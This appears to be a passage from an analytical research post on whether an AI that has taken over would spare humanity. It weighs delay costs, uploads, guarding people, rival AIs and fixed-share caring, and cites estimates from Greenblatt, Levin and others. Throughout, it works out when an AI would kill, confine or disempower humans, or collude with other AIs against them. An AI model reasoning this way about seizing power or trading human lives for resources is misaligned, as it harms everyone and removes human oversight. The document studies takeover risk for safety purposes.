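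The example AI, which would give up at most 8 million stars to save everyone, would wait ten minutes if each year of delay lost a billionth of the reachable stars. With Armstrong and Sandberg's 4 billion galaxies and Ord's rate of loss, it would wait about 50 minutes. If its probes could manage only 80% of the speed of light, it would have fewer stars to lose and would wait four and a half hours. At 50%, it would wait about 30 hours. All of these waits are shorter than the month that Greenblatt and Christiano have in mind.

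All of this assumes that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord says that this is the most widely accepted model but isn't settled, and that his limits may not apply if a very different model replaces it. If the acceleration stopped, galaxies would no longer move permanently out of reach. Waiting would still waste the starlight emitted in the meantime, which is the loss Bostrom begins with. The Sun has about 5 billion years of steady burning left, so a year's delay wastes about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light, about the same as Ord's rate for galaxies. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so a year's delay wastes a much smaller share of their light.

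### Ways to spare people

Of Greenblatt's options, keeping people only as uploads uses the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain. At that rate, scans of all 8 billion people would fit into about 130 grams of diamond whose atoms serve as bits, or about 7 kilograms of material as dense in data as DNA. Running the copies takes more resources than storing them, but still few. Bostrom estimates that a brain performs 10^17 operations per second or less, and that one star could support 10^42. Each running copy would then use about 38 watts of the star's output, compared with 100 watts for a living body.

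So uploads save an AI little by running on less power. Uploading people would use up far fewer resources than sheltering them only if it took less time, which is doubtful. A delay of about two days loses the AI a trillionth of the reachable universe. Scanning everyone in that time would mean processing about 50,000 people a second, which the AI could do only if it had built the scanners beforehand or had some faster method. Greenblatt himself expected scanning people to take about as long as sheltering them.

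Uploading people may not count as sparing them, either. Greenblatt counts it as death if the person didn't agree to it and wouldn't accept it on reflection. One reader pointed out that an AI could keep the copies paused in case it later met someone who wanted them. Greenblatt agreed that copies that never run are dead, but he thought running some would take so few resources that any motive would be enough.

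To keep the delay short, Greenblatt suggests that the AI expand at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters for everyone. It would then build them and move people in, pausing its expansion as needed so that environmental damage doesn't kill anyone in the meantime, and finish expanding afterwards. The delay would last only as long as the move, which he thinks would probably take under a month. Moving 8 billion people in a month means moving about 3,000 a second, roughly twenty times the rate at which the world's airlines carry passengers. That seems feasible for an AI with far more industry than we have, especially if it builds the shelters close to where people live.

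Preserving the Earth would slow the AI's expansion, because it couldn't use the planet as freely to get started. A reader of the forum copy of Redwood Research's notes asked how much slower it would be to start a Dyson sphere from the Moon and Mercury instead of from the Earth. Greenblatt answered that it should be less than three years and probably less than one. By comparison, Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels there and assuming that turning rock into working collectors takes five years. The work speeds up over time because each new collector adds power for mining.

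Those assumptions are deliberately cautious, and an AI that had taken over the Earth would probably start with much more than one square kilometre. Even if sparing the Earth added the full 31 years, the AI would lose about 93 galaxies, a tiny share of the total at six billionths, though several times Greenblatt's estimate.

The true figure depends mostly on how fast the AI's industry doubles. Suppose using up the Earth would let the AI start work in space with a thousand times as much equipment. Sparing the Earth then sets it back by ten doublings. If industry doubles every month, the delay is ten months, and Greenblatt's figure is about right. If it doubles every year, the delay is ten years and the loss is about two billionths.

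Which option the AI needs also depends on what it cares about. One commenter imagined an AI that cares about humans no more than about whales or chimpanzees. It would have to protect whole ecosystems, not just shelter people, and that would take more resources. Greenblatt thought it more natural for an AI to care most about humans, but accepted the point.

Waiting a year to preserve the Earth loses an AI about 300 billion times as many resources as giving people a star of their own a few decades later. An AI that cared about people only a little might therefore take their planet and give them a better home afterwards.

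Keeping humans alive would take attention as well as resources and time, because somebody has to notice the task, plan it and see it through. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that are unlike everything else they are doing, even when those priorities take few resources. He thinks an AI in the middle of a vast industrial project might handle this better than humans do. He also thinks it is plausible but unlikely that an AI would want people alive and never get around to it.

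### Why an impatient AI pays more

A patient AI that waits a month loses only the galaxies at the very edge of its range, because it values reaching the nearer ones a month later just as much. For an impatient AI, the same wait makes every galaxy it will ever reach worth a little less, so it can lose a far larger share of what it values.

Very mild impatience is enough to raise the loss from a month's delay to Greenblatt's limit of one part in a million. An AI reaches that limit if it values everything 0.0012% less for each year of waiting, and it then loses 60,000 times as much as a patient AI. At that rate, something would take about 58,000 years to lose half its value. People discount far faster than this when they save or borrow.

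Even less impatience is fatal to humans if the AI would give up only a set share of what it values. Suppose it would give up a billionth to spare people. If it is patient, a month's delay loses it one part in 60 billion, well within that limit. If it values things half as much for every 58 million years it has to wait, the same delay loses it a full billionth, the most it would accept. Fifty-eight million years is a very long time by human standards, but light takes nearly as long to reach the closest large cluster of galaxies.

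Greenblatt adds that several kinds of preference could have the same effect as impatience without being impatience in the ordinary sense, such as a need to finish something by a certain date. His estimate of what an AI would lose by giving up a star also assumes that the AI doesn't prefer resources close to the Earth. An AI that did might care about the planet itself. The Earth makes up about half the mass of the Sun's four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted rocky material near the Sun, and had little interest in other stars, would give up about half of that material by leaving the Earth to humans.

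### "That's a lotta galaxies"

The reader who debated delay with Greenblatt accepted that preserving the Earth loses a tiny fraction of resources, but called it "a lotta galaxies". By Ord's figures, a one-year delay loses about three galaxies and a three-year delay about nine. The one-month delay that Greenblatt expects for shelters loses a quarter of a galaxy.

A quarter of a galaxy is about 25 billion stars, or roughly three for every person alive. That loss is large in absolute terms, and anyone who calls it negligible has to say by what measure. The example AI values a person at a thousandth of a star, so the loss is about 3,000 times what it would give up to keep everyone alive, and it would not wait the month. An AI that would give up ten stars per person would wait, and would lose less than a third of the stars it was willing to give up.

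The absolute loss is also less certain than the share lost. If the AI's probes travel at half the speed of light and it wants only the bright galaxies, a year's delay loses about a fiftieth of a galaxy, well over a hundred times less than Ord's three galaxies. The share lost stays close to one part in 5 billion in both cases. An AI that weighs shares would therefore hardly need to know its probes' speed to decide whether to wait for us, but that speed could determine whether people live if the AI compares them with a fixed number of stars.

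## The cost of leaving humans free, or of sparing them in a struggle for power

Keeping people alive takes little energy and perhaps a month's delay, but those estimates are for an AI that nobody can threaten. If people or rival AIs could still beat it, sparing people might lower its chance of getting the galaxies. Even a very small drop in that chance can be a far greater loss to the AI than a month's delay.

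### What a small risk is worth

If leaving humans free raises an AI's chance of losing everything by p, its expected loss is p times the value of what it could achieve. An attempt to kill everyone could also go wrong, so p is the risk of leaving people free minus the risk of trying to kill them.

| Achievable stakes | Average loss if p is one in a thousand | Average loss if p is one in a billion |
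|---|---|---|
| One star | a thousandth of a star | a billionth of a star |
| One galaxy | 100 million stars | 100 stars |
| 4 billion galaxies | 4 million galaxies | 4 galaxies |

The example AI would give up at most 8 million stars to spare everyone alive. If it could never have more than the Sun, it would accept even a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing it. With one galaxy at stake, it would refuse that risk but accept a risk of one in a billion. With the whole reachable universe at stake, it would refuse both. An AI that would give up at most a billionth of everything would refuse any risk above one in a billion, whatever the stakes.

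These losses are far larger than the loss from delay. At Ord's rate, a patient AI would rather wait up to about five years than run a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, and up to about five million years than run a one-in-a-thousand risk. A month spent moving people into shelters would be the larger loss only if the risk were below roughly one in 60 billion.

It is hard to see how an AI could be confident of a probability that small. Suppose it is 99% sure that free humans pose no danger, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is one in a million. Its overall estimate is then one in a hundred million, ten times too high for an AI that would give up only a billionth of everything. So people's safety could depend on the AI's doubts about its own security, even if the AI is quite secure.

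### Guarding people instead of killing them

Soares worries that free people could build a second superintelligence, and a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that they would try to get around any monitoring. An AI that didn't care about people would kill them if that were even slightly easier than watching them. An AI that cared a little would have to weigh how much it valued them against the resources needed to watch them and the danger that remained.

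The commenter who proposed several AI guards for every human thought the guards would need few resources compared with what people's bodies use, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's total. The guards could also staff what the commenter called a "human habitat/retirement home".

The second claim holds even under very generous assumptions. If each person had ten guards, each doing as much computing as 10,000 human brains, the guards would use about 4 megawatts per person on Bostrom's figures for brains and stars. That is tens of thousands of times the power a human body uses, so the comparison with metabolism fails for guards this powerful. But guards for everyone would use only about one 12-billionth of the Sun's output, and a trillionth of the reachable universe contains about 400 million stars.

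The harder problem is whether the guards would always succeed. People might survive for billions of years, and in that time somebody could work out how to build a powerful AI and find a place to do it where the guards weren't looking. To keep the total risk below one in a billion until the Sun burns out, the AI would have to keep the average yearly risk below one in five billion billion.

But the danger wouldn't be spread evenly across those years. The AI would keep getting stronger, while it could hold people at roughly their present level of technology. It would also have less to lose on Earth once its probes had left at nearly the speed of light, because a rival that appeared here later would have little hope of overtaking them. The rival might take the solar system, but most of the galaxies would be beyond its reach. So the AI risks everything mainly before its probes have left and gained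 some distance. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also places the risk of extinction in the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, and suggests that this period might last longer than people usually expect.

### Survival without freedom

Guards make it safe for an AI to keep people alive by limiting what those people can do. To stop someone from building a rival AI, a guard has to watch them, control the computers they use and step in when necessary. People might live very well this way, perhaps better than anyone lives now, but they wouldn't be running their own affairs. Guarding people is therefore a reply to Soares's argument about survival, but it largely sacrifices their autonomy.

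An AI might not need to be so strict. If it had far more computing power than anyone could build on Earth, it could let people make whatever computers they liked and defeat any hostile AI that came out of them. People would be much freer, but the AI would have to trust its forecast of how a fight with a much smaller AI would go. It could still prefer guards even if the smaller AI was unlikely to win or do much damage.

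Some invented numbers show how much more an AI could lose by leaving people free than by keeping them alive under guard. Suppose guards hold the risk from humans to one in 100 billion, and letting people govern themselves would raise it to one in a million. For a patient AI, the guarded option, including a month's delay to build shelters, loses about one part in 37 billion of everything. Giving people their freedom loses about a millionth, or some 37,000 times as much. An AI willing to give up more than the first share but less than the second would keep people alive and under guard.

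A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* doubts that an outcome where people survive without real power is stable. The commenter says it rests on "a very fragile equilibrium", because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die out, and one that valued them a little more would share real power. But if people's freedom takes tens of thousands of times as much from the AI as their survival does, many AIs that care about people to quite different degrees would keep them alive without sharing power. The commenter's worry is more plausible if freedom and survival take similar amounts, which could happen if guards hardly reduce the risk from people or if free people are hardly dangerous.

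Fuller autonomy would also take resources, even if people posed no danger. The post points out that people confined to a small allotment of matter could never grow into minds as capable as the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. It treats this as the one harm that a superintelligence couldn't put right with few resources. If people received a thousandth of the reachable universe to grow into, the AI would give up 4 million galaxies, and better guarding would not reduce that number.

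### Sparing people during the takeover

An AI that hasn't yet won is in much more danger than one that has. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano noted that a weak AI may find it hard to make sure people aren't a threat without killing them. Suppose an AI thinks it would win 90% of the time if it killed many people and 89% of the time if it didn't. By sparing them, it gives up 1% of everything on average, or 40 million galaxies at full scale. Greenblatt counts a willingness to give up more than a thousandth of all resources as a large motivation to keep humans alive. An AI at that threshold would still kill these people, because sparing them would mean giving up ten times that much.

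Killing people might instead make the AI less likely to win. It would then give up nothing by sparing them, and even an indifferent AI would do so for as long as that remained true. Redwood Research's notes list some reasons to expect this, such as the AI's need to keep human allies for a while. In the comments, Greenblatt adds that human coups kill surprisingly few people and that plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. An AI that killed many people early on would provoke a stronger response, when it could have kept gaining power quietly.

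Several readers thought the comparison with coups was weak. People who seize a country usually want a population to rule, and they fear sanctions from abroad if they massacre it. An AI that doesn't need subjects or trade has neither reason to hold back. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill a majority of people or almost nobody, and that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share. He also asks how much killing more people would help an AI that had already killed some, for example whether killing 90% rather than 30% would improve its chances.

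His notes divide the expected deaths after an AI takeover among three causes.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AIs that actively want people dead, or want to do something to them as bad as death | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | about 25% of people on average | 5% |
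| All causes together | about 50% of people on average | about 25% |

The figure for industrial expansion rests on his guesses about small motivations. He gives an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive fails anyway. He lowers the 20% to about 15% because some AIs might care a lot and would then get past most of the obstacles. This leaves about a 28% chance that people have no effective protection, which he lowers slightly because some AIs may not want a rapid industrial expansion at all.

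A small weight on human survival bears mainly on the first row. Greenblatt says extremely small motivations are unlikely to reduce deaths much from the other two causes. Even if every AI had a small motive that reliably protected people from industrial expansion, his figures would still leave roughly a 9% chance of extinction, and a quarter or more of all people would die on average. Better estimates of energy, delay and distant galaxies can't remove that remaining danger.

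Greenblatt has changed his estimates several times. Under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone, which implies a one-in-three chance of extinction. He later edited the comment to say that he now thought mass death notably less likely, with perhaps a 40% chance that more than half of all people die and a 20% chance that more than 99% do. In the discussion of his notes, he became more pessimistic again. He put the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something similarly bad to them, at maybe 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at maybe 25%. If the second figure also refers to industrial expansion, as it seems to, it replaces the 15% in the table.

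He doesn't think these changes matter much for what people should do now. He thinks someone who raised their estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% should probably act in much the same way, since takeover would be terrible in either case.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin disagrees with Greenblatt and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, mainly because people would fight back and either defeat the AI or provoke it into exterminating them. He argues that industry could kill billions of people as a side effect only if the AI disempowered everyone almost instantly. The AI would also need to care enough about people to choose a gentler way of taking power, but too little to mind billions of deaths afterwards.

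If people resisted in this way, the AI would give up more by sparing them. A weight large enough to protect a peaceful population might not protect one trying to destroy the AI, so an AI could start out intending to spare people and change course when they fought back. But this depends on the resistance being dangerous. An AI with an overwhelming advantage faces little added risk even from a desperate population, and it can move people into shelters whether or not they cooperate.

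Levin also argues that killing about half of humanity is a narrow target. He compares it to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers. He acknowledges that the analogy is loose, and it fits accidental deaths better than deliberate ones. A pilot in a crash has little control over how many passengers die, but an AI that weighed each death separately could stop killing once the risk from the remaining people no longer outweighed their value to it, which might happen after any number of deaths.

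His last argument is a problem for the method of comparing weights with losses. When current AI systems defy people, he says, they usually seem to have lapsed into an erratic or malicious persona, and aren't calculating what resources they would gain or lose. If more powerful systems fail in similar ways, one might kill people even though it loses by doing so.

Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo. He gives 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% to a toll below 1%. He also says that, given a takeover, about 89% of people die in expectation. These figures fit together if the 63% consists almost entirely of futures without a takeover. The other two groups then total 37 points, and if half the people die on average in the middle group, expected deaths come to 33 points, which is about 89% of 37. On that reading, his figures imply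 that a takeover has about a 78% chance of ending in extinction or near-extinction and about a 22% chance of a toll in the middle range.

Greenblatt's 50% is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. Extinction alone accounts for half of it. In his breakdown for industrial expansion, a further 10% of futures have a high death toll short of extinction. These contribute about seven points to the average, so roughly 70% of people die in them on average. The larger disagreement is about how often people come through a takeover mostly unharmed. Greenblatt thinks that happens fairly often, while Levin's figures imply that it is rare.

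### Racing against other AIs

Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If all the AIs delay their expansion by a few days, they lose almost nothing in the long run, but an AI that delays while the others expand may end up with a much smaller share.

Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry, which doubles every month, and they eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their industry. If one stops growing for a month to move people into shelters, its rival becomes twice as large and stays twice as large as long as both then grow at the same rate. The AI that stopped gets a third of the reachable universe instead of half, so it loses a sixth of the total, or about 670 million galaxies. A three-day pause would lose it about 1.7% of the total.

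If both AIs had stopped for the month, each would have kept its half, and together they would have lost about one part in 60 billion. The caring AI therefore loses about 20 billion times as much by stopping alone as it would if both stopped. The human-protection term might easily outweigh the smaller loss but fall far short of the larger one.

Replying to Christiano, Soares wrote that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He attributed their disagreement to different views of how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, one AI will soon win and face no rivals, and it will then lose no more by sparing people than any secure AI would.

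The race would also be harmless if the AIs could agree to pause together. An AI that didn't care about people might agree in exchange for a very small share of the resources, since it would lose less than one part in 100 billion by pausing with the others. The caring AI would gladly give up that share to avoid losing a sixth of everything. Greenblatt accordingly lists competition as a reason small motivations might fail, but only if the AIs can't coordinate and an AI that spared people on its own would lose a substantial fraction of its resources.

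Whether AIs could make such agreements is disputed. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one person argued that AIs could simply trade unless their preferences were diametrically opposed, while another saw no reason AIs would coordinate more easily than humans do. Each AI would need some assurance that the other had really stopped, and each would be strongly tempted to cheat, because an AI that kept going in secret would gain as much as the honest one lost. More capable AIs might be able to inspect each other's code or monitor each other's factories, but the race could be over before they had built that trust.

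Agreement among AIs doesn't necessarily help people, either. It protects them only if at least one of the AIs cares enough to ask for their protection. The commenter who expected AIs to trade imagined them dividing up the universe and forgetting to include humanity in the negotiations. Another expected rival AIs to cooperate against humans even while fighting each other, much as the colonial powers did.

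### Does competition wear away slight care?

Any small preference the first AIs had for human survival may also disappear over many generations. AIs will build other AIs, and those that are better at seizing resources will leave more successors. If caring about people slows an AI down, its descendants will make up a shrinking share of the total. The usual reply is that wasting resources on endless competition is a bad outcome by nearly every AI's standards, so capable AIs should find a way to stop it. Whether the preference lasts would then depend on how much selection happens before they do.

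How far caring for people would set an AI back against its rivals depends a lot on what the care requires. A kilogram of machinery would need about a hundred doublings to reach roughly the mass of the Sun. If caring for people lowered an AI's growth rate by one part in a million throughout, then after a hundred doublings it would be only 0.007% smaller than a rival that doesn't care, and selection against it would be very weak. But if it stopped growing for one doubling period at the start, it would end that period half the size of its rival. Competition is therefore a serious threat to an AI that has to stop its factories to save people, but much less of a threat to one that only has to feed and guard them afterwards.

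A patient AI could also hide its minor preferences until the race was over. It could compete as ruthlessly as the others for thousands of years and build its telescopes later. It can't postpone human survival in the same way, because the people now alive would die unless it stored them first. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author suggests that digitizing everyone, then uploading or physically rebuilding them when convenient, might take the fewest resources. But the AI would still have to scan people during the race, when a delay of a few days matters most.

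Even if the first AIs did care about humans, they would have to pass that care on to their successors. The same post argues that minimal care for humanity could last indefinitely if the AIs are competent and coordinated enough to keep their descendants' values from drifting. The argument depends heavily on that condition. An AI under pressure from rivals might deliberately build successors without any preferences that slowed them down, and it might consider a preference for human survival one of the easiest to drop.

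Competition could also protect people. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants something that humans produce, such as zinc. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes less from them, because taking too much would drive them away and lose it future income. In his model, even an AI with no rivals leaves people something to live on if it is patient, because it can keep taking part of what they make. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish or escape and that cares little about the future.

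This result holds only if people keep producing something that the AI couldn't get more easily without them. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also assumes that mature superintelligences have no practical use for humanity. Thompson's model is more convincing for an earlier period, when AIs still depend on human labour and have reason to compete for it.

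Even then, moving would protect people only from theft. If several AIs are expanding their factories on Earth, people who flee to the gentlest of them will still face the heat from the others' factories. Greenblatt similarly argues that even if some AIs don't want rapid growth, the expansion will go ahead if even some others do, unless the AIs coordinate or somebody fights to stop it. An AI that cared about people could shelter those in its own territory, but to preserve the Earth it would also have to restrain its rivals.

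## Caring a fixed amount or giving a fixed share

The example AI won't wait a month for humanity, because it values everyone's survival at 8 million stars no matter how many stars it could have. An AI that would give up a billionth of whatever it could get would wait about five years. The first AI shows fixed-amount caring, which values human survival at a set quantity of other goods, while the second shows fixed-share caring, which gives human survival a set fraction of the AI's resources. Hopes that a very small weight will be enough mostly depend on AIs caring in the second way. The most direct argument about whether they would is in the comments on Redwood Research's notes.

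### Peaches and apples

The first commenter there, who objected that a billionth of the galaxies can still be an entire galaxy, thinks it is a fallacy to infer a "slight percentage of resources allocated" from "slight caring". Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys peaches every time, rather than apples 1% of the time. Even with some taste for variety, they might be happy with their five favourite fruits and never buy their tenth favourite.

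The same thing happens in any sum where each unit of resources earns a fixed number of points. Suppose each star earns a points when used for one goal and b points when used for another. If b is larger, moving a star from the first goal to the second raises the total by b − a, whether it is the first star moved or the last, so the AI moves all of them. The weights therefore determine only which goal gets all the stars, and a goal that earns 99% as much per star as the best one gets nothing.

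Unlike with apples, the AI only needs to secure human survival once. The example AI would give up one star for it and then stop. But if saving people delays the AI by a month, it loses about 25 billion stars. Survival then gives it about a third of a point for each star lost, when each star would have given it 1,000, so it chooses the stars over people, as it does over apples.

Greenblatt accepts the fruit example but says it describes a "slight preference" rather than slight caring. An AI with a slight preference would rather have humans survive than not, but it likes a spare galaxy more. By slight caring he means that the AI "will actually pay small costs at the margin" when it makes a decision. If an agent with a slight preference learns that it is extremely rich, it spends a smaller fraction of its wealth on the thing it prefers, while an agent that cares slightly keeps spending a billionth.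 Greenblatt predicts that AIs will care slightly in this sense.

So they mostly disagree about which kind to expect by default. In his notes, Greenblatt treats the cases where a small motive fails as exceptions, with a probability of about 20%. The commenter thinks small motives fail by default unless the AI has some extra mechanism that makes them matter, such as strongly diminishing returns or an intrinsic drive for variety. Greenblatt answers that he is assuming neither.

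The commenter also offers a toy model closer to how language models work. In it, an AI chooses what to replace each galaxy with, and one option is a preserved Earth. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with how much the AI cares about it, which is roughly how a language model turns scores into a choice of next word. If preserving an Earth takes one action with a one-in-a-million chance, an AI that fills 4 billion galaxies will do it about 4,000 times. But if it takes two actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the combined chance is one in a trillion and the AI will probably never do it. The care the AI shows when asked a quick question would then be missing from what it does over a long plan.

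This argument assumes that the model decides afresh at every step. If the first step commits the model, or if a model that has started to protect people tends to continue, the probabilities don't multiply. Still, the argument is a good reason not to infer a share of resources from a model's stated preferences.

### How fast the value of a star must fall

It is possible to work out how strong the diminishing returns would have to be. If sparing humans costs a fraction ε of the achievable stakes R, the AI's loss is V(R) − V(R − ε·R). For a small ε this is approximately

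ε·R·V′(R)

where V′(R) is the value of one more star to an AI that already has R of them. A larger universe makes the number of lost stars, ε·R, grow. With diminishing returns it also makes each star worth less. Which effect wins depends on how fast V′ falls.

A standard way to describe this is V′(x) = k·x^(−η). The constant k sets the units, and η (the Greek letter eta) measures how quickly extra resources lose their value. If η is 0, they never do, and V is linear. If η is 1, the value of another star halves each time the AI's resources double, and V is k times the natural logarithm of x. If η is 2, it falls to a quarter with each doubling. The AI's loss from sparing humans becomes approximately

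ε·k·R^(1−η)

When η is below 1, the exponent is positive and the loss grows with R. When η is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the loss doesn't depend on R. When η is above 1, the loss shrinks as R grows.

When each of five versions of the example AI can have one galaxy, they all value an extra star at 1,000 points and human survival at 8 billion. If sparing people causes a delay that loses a billionth of everything, each AI loses 100 stars, or about 100,000 points, so all five spare people. The table shows what happens when each of them can have 4 billion galaxies.

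| η | Value of one more star, in points | Loss from the delay, in points | Most the AI would give up to spare people | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 400 trillion | 8 million stars | Kills people |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.6 trillion | 2 billion stars | Kills people |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 6.3 billion | 5 galaxies | Barely spares them |
| 1 | 2.5×10^-7 | 100,000 | 320,000 galaxies | Spares them |
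| 2 | 6×10^-17 | 0.000025 | All but 12,500 galaxies | Spares them |

Mild diminishing returns aren't enough to protect people. With η at 0.25, the loss from delay is still 200 times what human survival is worth to the AI. With η at 0.5, the AI spares people, but it would kill them if the delay lost 1.3 billionths instead of one. For any η below 1, the loss from delay exceeds the value of human survival to the AI if the universe is big enough, however large the weight on survival. This never happens when η is 1 or above.

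But the reachable universe is finite, so an AI doesn't need to pass this test at every scale. The example AI would spare people with η at about 0.5 or more if the delay made it lose a billionth of its resources, and with η at about 0.3 or more if it lost one part in 60 billion, the loss from a month's delay at Ord's rate. These thresholds depend on the weight and on how much the AI would have valued a star when it had only one galaxy. Anyone who doesn't know those two values would want η to be at least 1.

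The case of η = 1 is the same thing as fixed-share caring. With V(x) = k·ln(x), the largest share φ that the AI would give up to spare people satisfies w = −k·ln(1 − φ), so

φ = 1 − e^(−w/k)

The share doesn't depend on R. In the table's example, k is 10^14 and the share is about one part in 12,500, which is 8 million stars out of one galaxy or 320,000 galaxies out of 4 billion. Greenblatt can say that he isn't assuming diminishing returns and still be describing an AI that acts as if it had them when it chooses between outcomes that are certain.

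An AI could make the same choices in two other ways. Its weight on human survival might grow in proportion to the stakes while the value of a star stays constant. Or it might score its other goals as percentages, caring about what fraction of the reachable universe contains telescopes rather than how many there are. Losing a billionth of the universe then lowers its score by a billionth of a fixed maximum. These AIs differ from the logarithmic one when they gamble. Given a choice between one galaxy for certain and a coin toss between a hundredth of a galaxy and fifty galaxies, the logarithmic AI takes the certain galaxy and the other two take the coin toss.

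### Ceilings and leftover goals

An AI's preferences might also have a built-in ceiling, like the cap that low-impact designs put on an AI's goal. Any η above 1 creates such a ceiling. As with that cap, people are safe however large the AI's resources become if the ceiling is lower than the weight on human survival.

A ceiling higher than the weight protects people only if the AI's score has already levelled off when it makes the decision. Suppose an AI gets a full score if it controls at least 60% of the reachable universe and zero otherwise. Its value is bounded, but if a rival is about to leave it with almost exactly 60%, losing another billionth could drop its score from full to zero. Whether people are protected depends on how steep V is around the point where the AI has to choose, and we can infer little about that from the ceiling alone.

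A real AI would probably have many goals, and they needn't all have the same η. If the AI adds up its scores on them, the goal whose returns diminish most slowly comes to dominate as resources grow. Suppose nearly everything the AI wants has logarithmic value, as in the table, but it also has a linear goal worth one point per star. Until it has about 1,000 galaxies, the AI has better uses for a star. After that, every further star goes to the linear goal. With 4 billion galaxies in reach, the AI loses 400 billion points from the delay, fifty times what human survival is worth to it.

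An AI with mostly humanlike preferences might therefore still kill everyone. Even if it valued comfort, knowledge and beauty with steeply diminishing returns, a weak desire to have as much of something as possible could lead it to do so. The outcome is better if the AI doesn't simply add its goals together.

### Is a fixed share a human bias?

Another comment in the thread accuses Greenblatt of assuming that a superintelligence will share human scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond about as strongly to a small quantity of something as to a much larger one. The writer calls this assumption "absolutely bonkers". They accept that human minds arguably do care in terms of fractions, but argue that a superintelligence is particularly unlikely to do the same, because general scope insensitivity would badly damage many of its abilities.

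Greenblatt replied that a superintelligence's preferences might not be completely linear, or might not be only about how matter ends up arranged. He thinks they could be very inhuman and still not be linear. He guessed that his critic thought any advanced mind would almost certainly have linear preferences at cosmic scale, which was not so obvious to him.

The objection confuses what an agent can work out with what it wants. An AI that values resources logarithmically can still count galaxies, plan expeditions to them and notice a billionth of a per cent missing from its fuel, even though it values the second billion galaxies less than the first. That preference is consistent, and an AI that acts on it loses only the share it chose to give up. Ignoring every small fraction would be harmful, since a billion separate losses of a billionth each would add up to most of what the AI had. But an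 AI could avoid that habit and still deliberately give people a billionth.

Giving a fixed fraction can be a good strategy. In Kelly betting, a gambler stakes a set proportion of their money on each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. On an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the right stake is 20%. A gambler who only wants the highest average winnings stakes everything every time, and has about one chance in 27,000 of not being broke after twenty bets. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups Kelly betting with other techniques that tend to maximise an expected logarithm. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, a later post in the series, he notes that Kelly bettors will almost certainly end up with all the money given enough time, so natural selection may have favoured people who think this way.

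Garrabrant says his case for this is far from sound. Even if he is right, his argument is about how to stake money when losses can ruin you, and an AI that already held the galaxies could stop caring about fractions once there was nobody left to bet against. But his argument weakens the claim that caring by shares must make an agent less capable.

Greenblatt's other reply is that people usually care about more than the final arrangement of matter. An AI that cared only about that arrangement would have no reason to make an exception for humans, who "just happened to be using the matter". It would kill aliens for the same reason, however little it would lose by leaving them alone. But even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by how much good they do in total, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy, he says.

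That seems right about most people, but it doesn't show that they care by shares. Someone who refuses to kill everyone in exchange for a galaxy may value humanity at a fixed amount that is more than a galaxy. Or they may give human life absolute priority, so that no number of galaxies could make up for the loss. A single refusal is compatible with all three views, so telling them apart takes choices at several very different scales.

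Another commenter doubts that humans would respect weaker beings in the way Greenblatt has in mind. The commenter imagines a planet of conscious aliens whose conventional morality says that the best future is to build a machine that turns everyone, including children, into paperclips. The aliens would strongly object to being diverted from this and wouldn't accept paperclips made elsewhere as a substitute. The commenter predicts that a significant faction of future humans would demand violent intervention. That may well be true, but those humans would intervene out of concern for the children, not to obtain the planet's matter. The example shows that human respect for others has limits, but not that large enough gains in resources would override it.

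### Minds made of several agents

Fixed shares are much easier to explain if an AI isn't one agent adding up one score. Christiano has described a mind as something like an economy of subagents, parts with their own goals that trade with one another. In this picture, an AI's kindness is the fraction of its subagents that are kind, or that were kind before they started making deals. He argues that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more chances there are for at least a trillionth of them to be kind.

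Suppose each subagent owns a fixed share of the AI's resources, and the kind ones own a trillionth. What they own doubles whenever the AI's resources double. If the AI has 4 billion galaxies, they have 400 million stars. This works even if no subagent has diminishing returns, because the kind ones can use their stars for people without persuading the others that this is the best use.

An AI has to slow its factories at the beginning, when it may own nothing beyond the Earth, so the kind subagents would have to trade galaxies that the AI won't reach for millions of years for a delay now. That should suit the other subagents, who want the galaxies and would get more of them. The trade only works if the subagents can trust each other to keep a bargain that long. A trillionth of the total would also be enough for a delay of just two days, so the kind subagents would need to give up more than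 that for a month.

Bargaining theory gives a similar result without any market. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two parties should settle on the outcome with the largest product of their gains, where each party's gain is what it gets beyond what it would have without a deal. Parties with unequal power can have unequal weights, which appear as exponents. If party i gets x_i stars, has weight α_i and would get nothing without a deal, the agreement maximises

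x_1^(α_1) · x_2^(α_2) · …

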